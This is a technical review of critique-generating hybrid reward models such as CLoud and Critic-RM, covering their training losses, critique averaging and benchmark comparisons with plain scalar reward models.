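But the inequality holds for KL(q ‖ p\*). With the terms reversed, the right-hand side is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true loss. The preference loss also differs from the derivation, because the formula uses critiques sampled from q, while Critic-RM trains on those that survive filtering. The latent-variable argument is a reason to combine a preference loss with a critique loss, but it doesn't prove that lowering Critic-RM's actual loss makes the labels more probable.

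*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that bounds based on Jensen's inequality don't work at all once a model reasons before scoring. The apparent contradiction with Yu and colleagues arises because the two papers average at different points. Yu and colleagues compare the responses under each pair of critiques and then average the resulting probabilities, whereas Feng and colleagues average each response's strength over its critiques before comparing the responses.

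Suppose one response has a strength of 0.9 under half its critiques and 0.1 under the rest, while its rival always has 0.5. Comparing the responses before averaging over critiques gives win probabilities of 0.64 and 0.17, which average 0.40. If the strengths are averaged first, both responses have a strength of 0.5 and the win probability is 0.50. The loss in Feng and colleagues' version contains the logarithm of a ratio of averages. The average in the denominator enters with the opposite sign, so Jensen's inequality bounds that part in the wrong direction. Their objection holds for their own formula but not for the one in Critic-RM.

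### Critiques first, scores last

Critic-RM's two losses also need different amounts of training. Yu and colleagues expect the critique writer to benefit from seeing many varied critiques, while a value head tends to overfit if it trains on the same pairs more than once. They deal with this by changing the weights over time:

loss = λ(t) × critique loss + (1 − λ(t)) × preference loss

Here λ, the weight on the critique loss, stays at 1 for the first pass through the data, then falls linearly to 0.1 during the second. Halfway through the second pass, the critique loss still has the larger weight, at 0.55 to 0.45. Because λ never reaches zero, the model still gets some training in writing critiques until the end.

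Yu and colleagues compared this schedule with constant weights and with a reversed schedule that trains the scores first. Both alternatives lowered RewardBench accuracy for both the summarising and ranking versions of Critic-RM. Two passes did better than one, but a third gave no further improvement.

The weakness of the reversed schedule is that the value head would learn from hidden states that then change as critique training continues. Like Critic-RM, CLoud trains on critiques before it adds the value head, although its λ stays constant afterwards. The larger difference is that CLoud generates a new set of critiques between the two stages, while Critic-RM uses only critiques generated before training.

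### Filtered in training, unfiltered in use

Critic-RM needs no teacher, but its filter causes some of the same mismatch that hurt CLoud's teacher-critique version. The filter drops pairs whose critiques favour the wrong response on average, so the critiques that the value head trains on lean towards the right response. When the finished model scores a new response, there is no label to filter by, and the critique it writes may well favour the wrong response. A value head trained on mostly reliable critiques could then give too much weight to the bad ones, as in the calculation with two clues.

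Removing the filter made Critic-RM less accurate, especially on Chat Hard, so filtering helps overall. But removing it changes the critiques for both heads at once and also brings back the discarded pairs, some of which are mislabelled. The language-modelling head should learn from good critiques, but the value head might do better with typical ones, so the value head could be trained on an unfiltered set while the language-modelling head is trained on the filtered one.

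DeScore offers more direct evidence of over-reliance on the critique. For its first training stage, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, the model DeScore is built on, write critiques of videos, and kept only those that agreed with the human preference. The critiques are self-generated, but filtering makes them differ from the model's usual output. Wang and colleagues then tried hiding the critique from the value head on a random share of the training examples, so that the value head had to judge some videos without one.

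| First-stage training | Accuracy on 1,469 pairs like the training data | Accuracy on VideoGen-Bench, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| Filtered critiques | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| Filtered critiques, sometimes hidden | 65.6% | 67.2% |

On pairs like the training data, hiding the critiques some of the time improved accuracy more than adding them had. On VideoGen-Bench, a separate set of 26,500 pairs of longer and sharper videos, adding the critiques produced most of the gain. Wang and colleagues also found that the score depended mainly on the critique when critiques were never hidden, but on both the video and the critique when they sometimes were. Some of the improvement may come from the extra practice that hiding critiques gives the value head as a plain scalar model. Neither CLoud nor Critic-RM uses this method, though it would be easy to add to either.

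### No reward for a useful critique

The preference loss treats each critique as fixed text. Training adjusts the network to score the responses better given that critique, without testing whether a different critique would have led to a better score. Xie and colleagues describe the critiques in CLoud and Critic-RM as mainly a by-product of the scoring.

The gap is easy to see in the full gradient, the direction in which training ought to move the weights. If L(c) is the preference loss with a critique c, and the model writes c with probability p(c), then

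gradient of the average loss = average of [gradient of L(c), with c fixed] + average of [L(c) × gradient of log p(c)]

The term with c fixed improves how the model scores a response given the critique it has written. The other term makes a critique less likely when it led to a high loss. CLoud and Critic-RM compute only the first term. The critique loss doesn't replace the second, because it trains the model to imitate every critique in the training set equally, whether or not the critique helped the value head. Critic-RM's filter partly substitutes for the second term, but it runs only once, before the value head exists. The preference loss can still alter the critiques unintentionally, because both heads share a network, and the critique loss is meant to limit these changes.

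Reinforcement learning can supply the missing term. LatentRM does this for a hybrid with a value head by rewarding each critique according to how probable it makes the correct ranking. *REAL* (2026) describes a similar two-part method for judges that write a numeric score, with one term for the reasoning and another for the score.

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between fixed and trained critiques. Their model, BTPO, writes its thoughts about a single response and is then asked whether the response is good. The probability that it answers "Yes" is used as the response's strength, in place of a value head. During training, the model writes four sets of thoughts per response. Suppose these lead to "Yes" with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for a preferred response. Dividing each probability by their sum gives weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and training favours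 the thoughts with larger weights. For a rejected response, the sign flips, and the thoughts that made it look good become less likely.

They also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models from the same starting point, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with and without thoughts that the untrained model had written in advance.

| Training method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
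|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no thoughts | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, fixed thoughts | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| BTPO, trained thoughts | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| BTPO without the pair weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |

Fixed thoughts added at most one point. Trained thoughts added more, though only the mathematics gain is clearly larger than the noise expected from test sets of 784 to 1,000 pairs. The comparison is a little unfair to CLoud and Critic-RM because their models learn to imitate selected critiques, while the fixed thoughts came from a small model with no training as a critic. BTPO also derives its score differently from the other models, so the thoughts may not account for all of the improvement.

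The pair weight in the last row is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. The same factor, 1 − P, makes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss concentrate on pairs the model ranks incorrectly. If reinforcement learning on the critiques omits this weight, every pair counts equally however well the model already handles it, and accuracy in mathematics drops by almost 20 points.

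DeScore also trains its critiques by reinforcement learning, but the reward does not include the value head's score. After the first stage, the model writes eight critiques for each video. Each critique is rewarded for following the required format, for the accuracy of its sub-scores on aspects such as style and camera movement, and for its length. Training favours critiques with higher rewards than the others in their group. Being correct about these details need not make a critique useful to the value head. The value head is trained at the same time, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the newly written critiques.

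When Wang and colleagues left out the Bradley-Terry loss and trained only the critiques, accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell from 67.2% after the first stage to 64.8%. With both losses, it rose to 76.8%. They attributed the drop to a value head that no longer matched the critiques it had to score. On pairs similar to the training data, training only the critiques raised accuracy from 65.6% to 69.1%, while using both losses raised it to 73.4%. No experiment continued to train the value head while leaving the critiques unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the final gain came from the reinforcement learning.

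## Averaging the score over several critiques

A hybrid model's score depends partly on which critique it happens to write, and averaging over several critiques reduces this dependence. The model samples N critiques of a response at a temperature above zero, the value head scores the response with each one, and the final score is the mean:

final score = (1/N) Σ r(x, y, cᵢ)

With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the model always picks the most probable next token, so all N critiques would be the same. Ankner and colleagues call the averaging self-consistency, after a method in which a language model solves a problem several times and keeps its most common answer. They take the mean instead of a vote because value-head scores are almost never exactly equal. The amount of computation grows quickly, since best-of-16 selection with 16 critiques per response requires 256 critiques for one prompt.

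### When averaging can change a ranking

Suppose that, over an unlimited number of critiques, the preferred response would score 0.04 higher on average than the rejected one. That is about the gap CLoud gave the two explanations of perfect information. Suppose also that each response's score varies from critique to critique along a bell curve with standard deviation s. With N independent critiques per response, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of s√(2/N), so

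P(wrong order) = Φ(−0.04 / (s√(2/N)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Standard deviation of the scores | 1 critique each | 4 critiques each | 16 critiques each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 44% | 39% | 29% |

When the noise in a score is 0.01, a single critique almost never reverses the order of the responses, so averaging helps little. At 0.05, averaging corrects nearly every reversal. At 0.20, the model still gets the order wrong 29% of the time after averaging 16 critiques, because halving the noise takes four times as many critiques.

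Averaging is just as effective at removing lucky successes. If the average gap is −0.04, meaning the wrong response scores higher on average, one critique per response still ranks the pair correctly 29% of the time when s is 0.05. With 16 critiques per response, that drops to 1%. If a benchmark of 1,000 pairs has 100 pairs this close, and the right response scores higher on average in 60 of them, one critique per response gets about 54 of the 100 right and 16 critiques get about 60. This raises accuracy on the whole benchmark by roughly half a percentage point. If the right response scored higher on average in only 40 of the close pairs, averaging would lower accuracy by the same amount.

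### Gains on benchmarks

Ankner and colleagues averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. On RewardBench, only the Reasoning category improved. With the number of critiques that worked best, the gain was 0.70 points (about ten pairs) for the 8B model and 0.49 points (about seven pairs) for the 70B model.

Ankner and colleagues also grouped the Reasoning pairs by the average number of sentences in the two responses, as a rough count of reasoning steps. The 8B model improved consistently only on responses of one or two sentences. In every longer group, accuracy fell once the model averaged more than eight critiques. They conclude that averaging suits short reasoning. However, the category includes computer programs, which may contain hardly any sentences even when they are complicated, so the shortest group may be largely code. The decline on longer answers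 would be expected if the critiques usually miss the same error, because averaging then makes the wrong ranking more certain.

Averaging 16 critiques made no difference to best-of-N selection on ArenaHard at either model size. Noise should do more harm there than in pairwise comparisons, because any of up to 16 responses can be selected on the strength of one overly favorable critique. Either the scores weren't very noisy or the top responses were so similar in quality that choosing between them hardly affected the win rate.

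Yu and colleagues found larger gains with 32 critiques at a temperature of 0.95. They tested both versions of Critic-RM and their own retrained CLoud on RewardBench.

| Model | Overall, one critique | Overall, 32 critiques | Change in Chat | Change in Chat Hard | Change in Reasoning | Change in Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud, retrained | 87.6 | 88.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | +1.7 | +2.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | 89.6 | 90.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
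| Critic-RM, ranking | 90.5 | 91.0 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Nearly all the improvement is in Reasoning and Safety. Yu and colleagues count safety as a reasoning task because the model has to work out whether a refusal is right. Ankner and colleagues saw no gain there. The higher temperature may explain the difference, since it produces more varied critiques, but the two experiments also differ in training data, starting model and number of critiques.

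In MM-RLHF, the hybrid for images and video, Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, scored each response several times and averaged the scores, but performance declined. They attribute this to the occasional inaccurate critique. Averaging can make such a critique more harmful than it is when each response gets only one, because a single extreme score can outweigh the others. Suppose the rejected response always scores 0, while seven in eight critiques of the preferred response lead to 0.04 and one in eight leads to −0.40. A single critique gives the right order 87.5% of the time. The mean of eight is above zero only if none of them is bad, which happens 34% of the time. The median, the midpoint of the eight scores in order, would be right 99% of the time. CLoud and Critic-RM also use the mean, and trying a median would require no extra critiques.

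Liu and colleagues compared averaging in a hybrid model, a CLoud model they built themselves, with averaging in a written-score model, DeepSeek-GRM. Both are based on Gemma-2-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. The figures below are averages over RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB.

| Model | Greedy decoding | One sample | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud, rebuilt | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
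| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

Increasing the number of sampled critiques from one to eight improves the hybrid by 0.3 points and the written-score model by 2.7. Much of the 2.7-point gain recovers a loss that sampling itself caused. Developers who wanted only one score could use greedy decoding, and compared with that baseline, averaging eight samples improves the hybrid by 0.1 points and the written-score model by 0.7.

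Averaging also breaks many of the ties between whole-number written scores, a benefit that matters little for a value head. *CE-RM* (2026) describes another written-score model and says that averaging reduces ties there too. Judges can get some of this benefit without extra samples. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it and took the mean, which beat the most probable score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

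### Varied critiques, steady scores

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for the hybrid's small gain, which is that the critiques changed a lot from sample to sample but the scores varied little. They don't give a figure for the variation, but their detailed results fit the explanation. On four of the five PPE test sets with checkable answers, averaging eight critiques gave the same accuracy as greedy decoding to one decimal place, and on the fifth the accuracy differed by 0.1 points. The scores must have varied somewhat, however, because a single sampled critique lowered average accuracy on the five sets from 62.4% to 62.0%.

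The variation in a response's score across critiques matters only relative to the gaps between the scores of different responses. Even a standard deviation of 0.05 would reverse many of CLoud's rankings if those gaps are typically 0.02 to 0.04.

One possible cause is that the value head relies mostly on the response rather than the critique. Liu and colleagues' version might be especially prone to this because, unlike the original CLoud, it uses separate networks to write critiques and to score. The scoring network is a full 27B model that can assess the response without the critique. If this is the cause, more varied critiques won't help until the value head is trained differently.

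The critiques might also differ only in wording. Ten critiques can all praise a response and miss the same arithmetic error, and a value head that responds to their meaning should then return nearly the same score each time. This is plausible because CLoud tends to describe both responses as "generally helpful". A higher temperature or more varied instructions could then make averaging more useful, if some of the new critiques identify the error.

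The experiments with human critiques in MM-RLHF and teacher critiques in the original CLoud show that a value head can use the critique, but they don't show whether Liu and colleagues' value head does.

Swapping critiques while keeping the response fixed could separate the two causes. One way is to reverse the critique's verdict and check whether the score changes, but the edited critique might also contain new information. *CRoS* (2026) raises this problem for tests of written reasoning. If altering a model's reasoning steps changes its answer, the model may depend on its reasoning or may just be reacting to the altered content. CRoS therefore shuffles the steps without changing their content and checks whether the answer becomes less probable. Shuffling is less useful for critiques, which are often lists of separate points that make sense in any order.

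A better test would use only critiques that the model wrote itself. Researchers could take responses with known errors, sample perhaps 30 critiques of each, and have people mark which ones identify the error. If nearly all the critiques of a response agree about the error, they differ mainly in wording. If many find the error and many miss it, but the scores are almost the same, the value head is insensitive to the difference. Researchers could also reword some critiques without changing their meaning. If rewording changes the score as much as finding the error does, the variation is mostly noise, which averaging can remove.

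CE-RM makes a related measurement for written scores. Its model first writes criteria for a task, then evaluates the response against them. The paper compares how much the scores vary across four evaluations under one set of criteria and across four different sets. With a similar total number of samples, four sets of criteria with two evaluations each gave the best accuracy. A hybrid could sample different criteria before each critique, so that the critiques cover different aspects of the response.

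### Giving some critiques more weight

CLoud and Critic-RM give every critique equal weight, but there are other ways to combine critiques without judging them. Feng and colleagues average a response's strength, which for a value head would be exp(r), instead of its score. Suppose two critiques of one response lead to scores of 2 and −2, while another response always scores 0.5. The second response has the higher mean score (0.5 versus 0), but the first has the higher mean strength (3.76 versus 1.65) because averaging strengths gives more influence to critiques that lead to high scores. For scores as close to zero as CLoud's, the two methods almost always agree.

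Liu and colleagues filtered the samples with a plain scalar model, which they call a meta RM. They trained it to predict whether a judgement written by DeepSeek-GRM leads to the right ranking, and kept only the half of the samples that it rated highest. This raised the overall result from 70.6 to 72.0 with eight samples and from 71.0 to 72.8 with 32.

Better critiques may not fully explain this gain, because the filter also receives the responses as input and can act as a second reward model. When the filter kept only one of the 32 samples, accuracy on PPE's checkable answers rose from 60.4% to 65.2%, while accuracy on RMB fell from 69.7% to 65.2%. Both accuracies moved closer to those of Liu and colleagues' plain scalar model, which scored 66.7% on the same PPE answers and 57.9% on RMB. To show that better critiques help, a hybrid with such a filter would need to beat a simple average of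 its own score and a plain scalar model's.

Another option is to favour critiques that agree with the rest. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a model that writes its verdict, and rewards critiques that are close in meaning to the model's others. When the researchers gave extra reward to the less similar half instead, performance fell. This suggests that unusual critiques are less reliable on average, but favouring agreement doesn't help when most critiques miss an error that an unusual one finds.

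The nearest later experiment on critique sampling is in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which scores video descriptions by the probability that a model answers "Yes" after writing a critique, rather than with a value head. Using five critiques instead of one raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points in five categories. In another version, the model answered before writing the critique, so sampling more critiques shouldn't have affected the score, but accuracy still changed by −1.9 to +3.7 points. Something else must have varied between the runs, and it could also explain the gains from averaging.

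## Accuracy with and without the critique

Five papers compare a hybrid with a plain scalar model trained from the same, or nearly the same, starting model and preference data. The hybrid's accuracy ranges from 10 points higher than the scalar model's to almost 13 points lower.

| Source and hybrid | Starting model | Training data | Test | Plain | Hybrid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
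| Ankner and colleagues, CLoud | Llama-3-8B | Responses from one small chat model, labelled by a 405B model | RewardBench | chart only | chart only | +4.65 |
| Ankner and colleagues, CLoud | Llama-3-70B | Same | RewardBench | about 77.0 | about 82.8 | +5.84 |
| Yu and colleagues, CLoud retrained | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Public human-labelled pairs plus synthetic mathematics and safety pairs | RewardBench | 86.4 | 87.6 | +1.2 |
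| Yu and colleagues, Critic-RM, summarising | Same | Same | RewardBench | 86.4 | 89.6 | +3.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, Critic-RM, ranking | Same | Same | RewardBench | 86.4 | 90.5 | +4.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, CLoud rebuilt | Gemma-2-27B | Preference data from a set of 237,000 examples | Mean of four benchmarks | 68.6 | 68.7 | +0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MM-RLHF | A 7B model for images and text | 120,000 human-ranked pairs | Their own 170 pairs | 75 | 85 | +10 |
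| *BaseReward*, MM-RLHF design rebuilt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 200,000 pairs | Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 70.0 | 60.4 | −9.6 |
| *BaseReward*, MM-RLHF design rebuilt | Same | Same | VL-RewardBench, category mean | 75.6 | 62.8 | −12.8 |

The CLoud paper gives the gains as numbers but shows the scores only in a chart. Yu and colleagues read the approximate 70B figures from that chart.

### CLoud on Llama-3

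Ankner and colleagues started from Llama-3 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. At each size, they trained a plain model and a hybrid model on the same responses and labels, twice each with different random seeds. The hybrid did better in all four RewardBench categories, and in Chat and Safety the 8B hybrid beat the 70B plain model.

Both designs were tuned, though not equally. The search for the 8B plain model covered three learning rates, then one, two or three passes through the data. CLoud's search also covered three weights for the critique loss. At 70B, the plain model's search covered only two learning rates and the higher one won, so an even higher rate might have done better. At both sizes, CLoud did best at the lowest rate tried, so it may have had room to improve too. A slightly longer search is unlikely to explain a gap of about five points.

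The low scores are a bigger limitation. The plain 70B model reached about 77%, while ArmoRM, a plain scalar model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 90.8% on the same categories. The 70B model may have scored low partly because all the training responses came from a single small model. Writing critiques cut its error rate by about a quarter, from 23% to 17%, but a weak model makes many errors that are easy to fix. The experiment doesn't show whether critiques would help a model as accurate as ArmoRM.

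### Critic-RM on Llama-3.1

Yu and colleagues began with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and trained a plain model and their own version of CLoud on the preference pairs they used for Critic-RM. (Critic-RM's filter then removes some of those pairs, so its final training set is smaller and probably cleaner.)

Critic-RM's reported gain over the plain model is 3.7% to 4.7%. These are relative increases, equal to 3.2 and 4.1 points. The plain model's four category scores average 86.2, not the printed 86.4. The ranking version's Reasoning score is 90.6 in the main results, but the paper's test-by-test figures give 89.2. The same calculation reproduces the summarising version's Reasoning score exactly. With both corrections, the gains would be 3.4 points for the summarising version and 3.9 for the ranking version.

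Most of the improvement is in one category.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| CLoud, retrained | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| Critic-RM, summarising | −0.3 | +2.5 | +0.9 | +10.7 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | −0.8 | +5.1 | +2.6 | +10.3 |

The three categories other than Safety average 86.9 for the plain model, 87.1 for CLoud, 88.0 for the summarising version of Critic-RM and 89.2 for its ranking version. Without Safety, CLoud's advantage almost disappears, and Critic-RM's shrinks to 1.1 points for the summarising version and 2.3 for the ranking version. The standard error of an overall RewardBench score at this level is about 0.7 points, so CLoud's total gain of 1.2 points could be due to chance, but Critic-RM's total gain is too large for that.

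The plain model's training data included a public set of safe and unsafe responses and synthetic prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. But Critic-RM had an extra advantage because its safety prompt is very close to the rule used to label responses in RewardBench's Safety category.

RewardBench probably understates the benefit of Critic-RM's critiques in mathematics. People wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and the two groups format the final answer differently. A reward model can therefore pick the right solution by its formatting alone. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the incorrect solutions to match the format of the correct ones, the plain model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%. The two versions of Critic-RM lost only 0.7 and 0.4 points, so their lead over the plain model grew from 3.4 and 1.8 points to 6.1 and 4.8.

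Yu and colleagues also tested the models on three datasets unlike the training data. CrossEval has prompts that need one skill, such as coding, or two skills together. QA Feedback has answers to open-ended questions, and SHP has Reddit replies, where the preferred reply is the one readers rated higher.

| Test set | Pairs | Plain | CLoud, retrained | Critic-RM, summarising | Critic-RM, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
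| CrossEval | 1,181 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| QA Feedback | about 2,000 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 60.2 |
| SHP | 3,000 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 66.2 |

The reported average improvement of 4% is again relative and comes to about 2.6 points. These gains are smaller than those on RewardBench, but they are better evidence that critiques help with ordinary judgements of quality, because none of the three datasets is mainly about safety.

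Yu and colleagues also argue that critiques help most on prompts that combine skills. The ranking version's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 79.3% on prompts that mix coding and reasoning, which fits this claim, but it did not improve on prompts that mix tool use and reasoning. The summarising version gained about as much on single skills as on combinations. The seven groups average only about 170 pairs each, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

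In another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the amount of training data. Critic-RM beat the standard model when both had 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the labels, and they conclude that 10% is enough for Critic-RM to overtake the standard model. This would make the method most attractive to developers who have few labels but can afford to generate critiques.

### CLoud on Gemma-2

Liu and colleagues used CLoud as a baseline for DeepSeek-GRM, their model that writes its scores as text. They trained CLoud's value head on the same preference data as a plain scalar model. CLoud and the scalar model have nearly identical overall scores but differ on individual benchmarks.

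| Benchmark | Plain | CLoud, rebuilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 82.0 | +0.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 68.3 | 67.1 | −1.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 62.4 | −4.3 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 63.4 | +5.5 |

On the last three benchmarks, the gains and losses cancel exactly, and both models average 64.3.

The RMB gain comes entirely from harmlessness. On harmlessness pairs, the plain model scored 51.0%, barely better than guessing, and the hybrid scored 66.1%. On the best-of-N version of the test, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 41.7%. On helpfulness, the hybrid was 1.9 points worse on pairs and 0.7 points better on best-of-N.

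The losses on checkable answers are largest for code, where accuracy on MBPP-Plus, a set of short programming problems, fell from 68.8% to 59.0%. The hybrid also lost 4.4 points on competition mathematics, 4.0 on following precise instructions and 3.3 on graduate-level science questions, but stayed level on a broad test of knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of reasoning problems and their solutions, while models that judge in words need stronger reasoning to examine a solution properly. That could also explain the hybrid's losses, if its value head gives weight to a critique that misses a bug.

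The RewardBench row is less reliable than the others. In the paper's detailed results, the plain model's four category scores average 87.1, but its printed total is 81.7. For PairRM, another baseline, which compares two responses directly, the categories average 81.7 and the printed total is 87.1. Either the two totals or the two sets of category scores were swapped. If the totals were swapped, the plain model's overall score should be 70.0, which puts the hybrid 1.3 points behind. If the category scores were swapped, the printed tie stands. CLoud doesn't come close to the gains that Ankner and colleagues found in either case.

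### Reward models for images and text

The MM-RLHF hybrid scored 10 points higher than its plain counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' own test. The test had only 170 pairs, so the two models differed by 17 pairs. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, with responses from the same models and rankings by the same annotators.

*BaseReward* (2025) tested the same design on two outside benchmarks and found large drops in accuracy. It trained the hybrid on the same preference pairs as a scalar model without critiques and several models that write their scores as text. GPT-4o wrote the example critiques, but without the human notes that Zhang and colleagues had given it.

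On Multimodal RewardBench, which has about 5,000 pairs, the hybrid trails by 9.6 points overall, at 60.4 against 70.0. When each of the seven categories counts equally, it trails by only 0.6 points, at 63.9 against 64.5.

| Category | Plain | Hybrid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 65.1 | 54.8 | −10.3 |
| Preference | 62.1 | 55.2 | −6.9 |
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 62.7 | −6.8 |
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 63.4 | −15.1 |
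| Coding | 49.3 | 52.3 | +3.0 |
| Safety and bias | 42.9 | 78.5 | +35.6 |
| Questions about images | 84.3 | 80.2 | −4.1 |

The hybrid was less accurate than the plain model in five of the seven categories, but its gain in safety and bias nearly offset those losses. The plain model scored 42.9% in safety and bias, which is worse than guessing.

On VL-RewardBench, which has no safety category, the hybrid did worse in every category, by 11.7 points on reasoning, 12.3 on spotting hallucinations (claims that don't match the image) and 14.5 on general questions.

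Part of that gap could come from the value head. In a separate experiment, *BaseReward* compared heads for the plain model on VL-RewardBench. A single linear layer gave a category mean of 70.3, and a two-layer head gave 75.6, the same mean as the plain model in the main comparison. If the hybrid had a single layer, that difference could account for about 5 of the 12.8 points.

Yi-Fan Zhang, the first author of both papers, led the development of the original hybrid and was on the team that rebuilt it, so a careless copy is an unlikely explanation for this result. The team blamed the critiques, noting that the original did slightly better with human notes, which are hard to collect at scale. It then chose the plain design for the rest of its work.

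### Gains in safety, mixed results on correctness

In the comparisons that report separate scores for each category, critiques help most on safety. If critiques help by letting a reward model reason before it scores, the largest gains should instead be in mathematics and code.

| Hybrid | Change on safety tests | Change on mathematics, code or other checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| CLoud, retrained by Yu and colleagues | +5.2 | −0.4 |
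| Critic-RM, summarising | +10.7 | +0.9 |
| Critic-RM, ranking | +10.3 | +2.6 |
| CLoud, rebuilt by Liu and colleagues | +15.1 (RMB pairs) | −4.3 (PPE) |
| MM-RLHF design in *BaseReward* | +35.6 | −15.1 in mathematics, +3.0 in coding |

One possible exception is the Safety category in Liu and colleagues' RewardBench results. If the category scores are labeled correctly, their hybrid scored 56.2% on Safety (averaging eight critiques), much worse than the plain model's 75.7%. If the labels are swapped, the plain model scored 52.3% and the hybrid did slightly better.

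The general pattern probably arises because language models already encode a good deal of information about which requests are dangerous before any reward training. Writing a critique can put that information into text, which the value head can then use. A plain model has to learn from its preference pairs what makes a response unsafe, and it may learn very little if few pairs concern safety. *BaseReward* gives a similar explanation for why written-score models do well on safety and coding, and suggests that a plain model might catch up with more training data in those areas. Yu and colleagues' plain model had safety data but still trailed by 10 points, so extra data may not close the whole gap.

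To judge a proof or a program, the critique has to find any particular error in it. A model that can't find the error will write a favourable critique of a wrong answer. Losses on correctness aren't inevitable, though. The original CLoud improved on RewardBench's Reasoning category, and Critic-RM's lead in mathematics grew once the formatting clue was gone. Critic-RM's instruction to solve each mathematics problem first may have helped.

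### From pairs to best-of-N

CLoud's advantage is smaller when the reward model has to choose among many responses. In Ankner and colleagues' ArenaHard test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the responses, and the judge compared each reward model's choice with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 16 responses to choose from, CLoud's win rate was higher than the plain model's by 1.84 percentage points for the 8B reward models and 0.89 for the 70B ones. The researchers averaged the results over four sets of sampled responses because the win rate varied a lot between sets. CLoud did at least as well as the plain model at every number of responses they tried.

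These gains look small beside 4.65 and 5.84 points of accuracy, but a simple model suggests that they are about the right size. Suppose that the quality of the 16 responses follows a bell curve and that the reward model's scores have a correlation ρ with quality. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

average quality of the chosen response = 1.77 × ρ

where quality is in standard deviations above the average response, and 1.77 is the expected quality of the best of 16. A reward model with 70% pairwise accuracy has a ρ of 0.59, and its choices are 1.04 standard deviations above average. At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71 and the choices are 1.25 above average. Five more points of accuracy therefore make selection about 20% more effective. If picking with the plain model raises the win rate by 10 points over a random choice, picking with the better model would raise it by about 12.

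A more serious concern is that the 405B model that judged the ArenaHard comparisons had also labelled the training pairs, using ArenaHard's own judging prompt, and written CLoud's teacher critiques. Both reward models learned from its labels, but only CLoud also learned from its critiques. Some of CLoud's advantage may therefore come from predicting this judge's preferences more closely, and a different judge or human voters might not find the same improvement.

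Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers a judge model grades out of 10. They used each reward model to choose from 16 responses by the 8B Llama-3.1-Instruct model, and then from 16 by the 70B model. Both versions of Critic-RM chose better responses than the plain reward model. The results appear only in a chart whose scale runs from about 8 to 8.75, so the differences are a fraction of a point.

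On RMB's best-of-N tests, Liu and colleagues' hybrid gained mainly on harmlessness, just as it did on pairs.

Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because training keeps changing the language model to raise its scores and may lead it to responses that the reward model overrates. Frick et al. found that a better benchmark score does not guarantee success there. Ankner et al. and Yu et al. both use best-of-N as a stand-in for reinforcement learning.

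Zhang and colleagues did use a hybrid's scores in training, but in a more limited role. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on preference pairs instead of having it write new responses for a reward model to score. The hybrid scored both responses in each pair, and pairs with a larger gap between the scores had more influence on training. They report that this weighting added to the improvement from their new dataset. But a plain reward model also produces score gaps, so the result doesn't show that the critiques were necessary.

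*BaseReward* includes full reinforcement learning, but with a plain scalar model as the reward, partly because it is cheaper to run.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so the spread in their results can't be attributed to any single factor, though some explanations fit better than others.

How much critiques help probably depends on the starting model. CLoud gained 5.84 points on a 70B base model, but only 1.2 when Yu and colleagues retrained it on a 70B model that could already follow instructions. Without critiques, the reward model built on the instruction-following model was about nine points better than the one built on the base model, which left less for critiques to fix. Yu and colleagues also changed the preference data and the source of the labels, which may account for some of the difference. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*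 (2024), which gives the reward model critiques written by other models, also found the largest benefits with weak starting models and little data.

The amount of data may also explain part of the difference. The two comparisons with the least favourable results, from Liu and colleagues and *BaseReward*, both used around 200,000 examples. With that many, a plain model may learn from the labels much of what a critique would have added. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would account for the hybrid losing its advantage but not for it falling 10 points behind.

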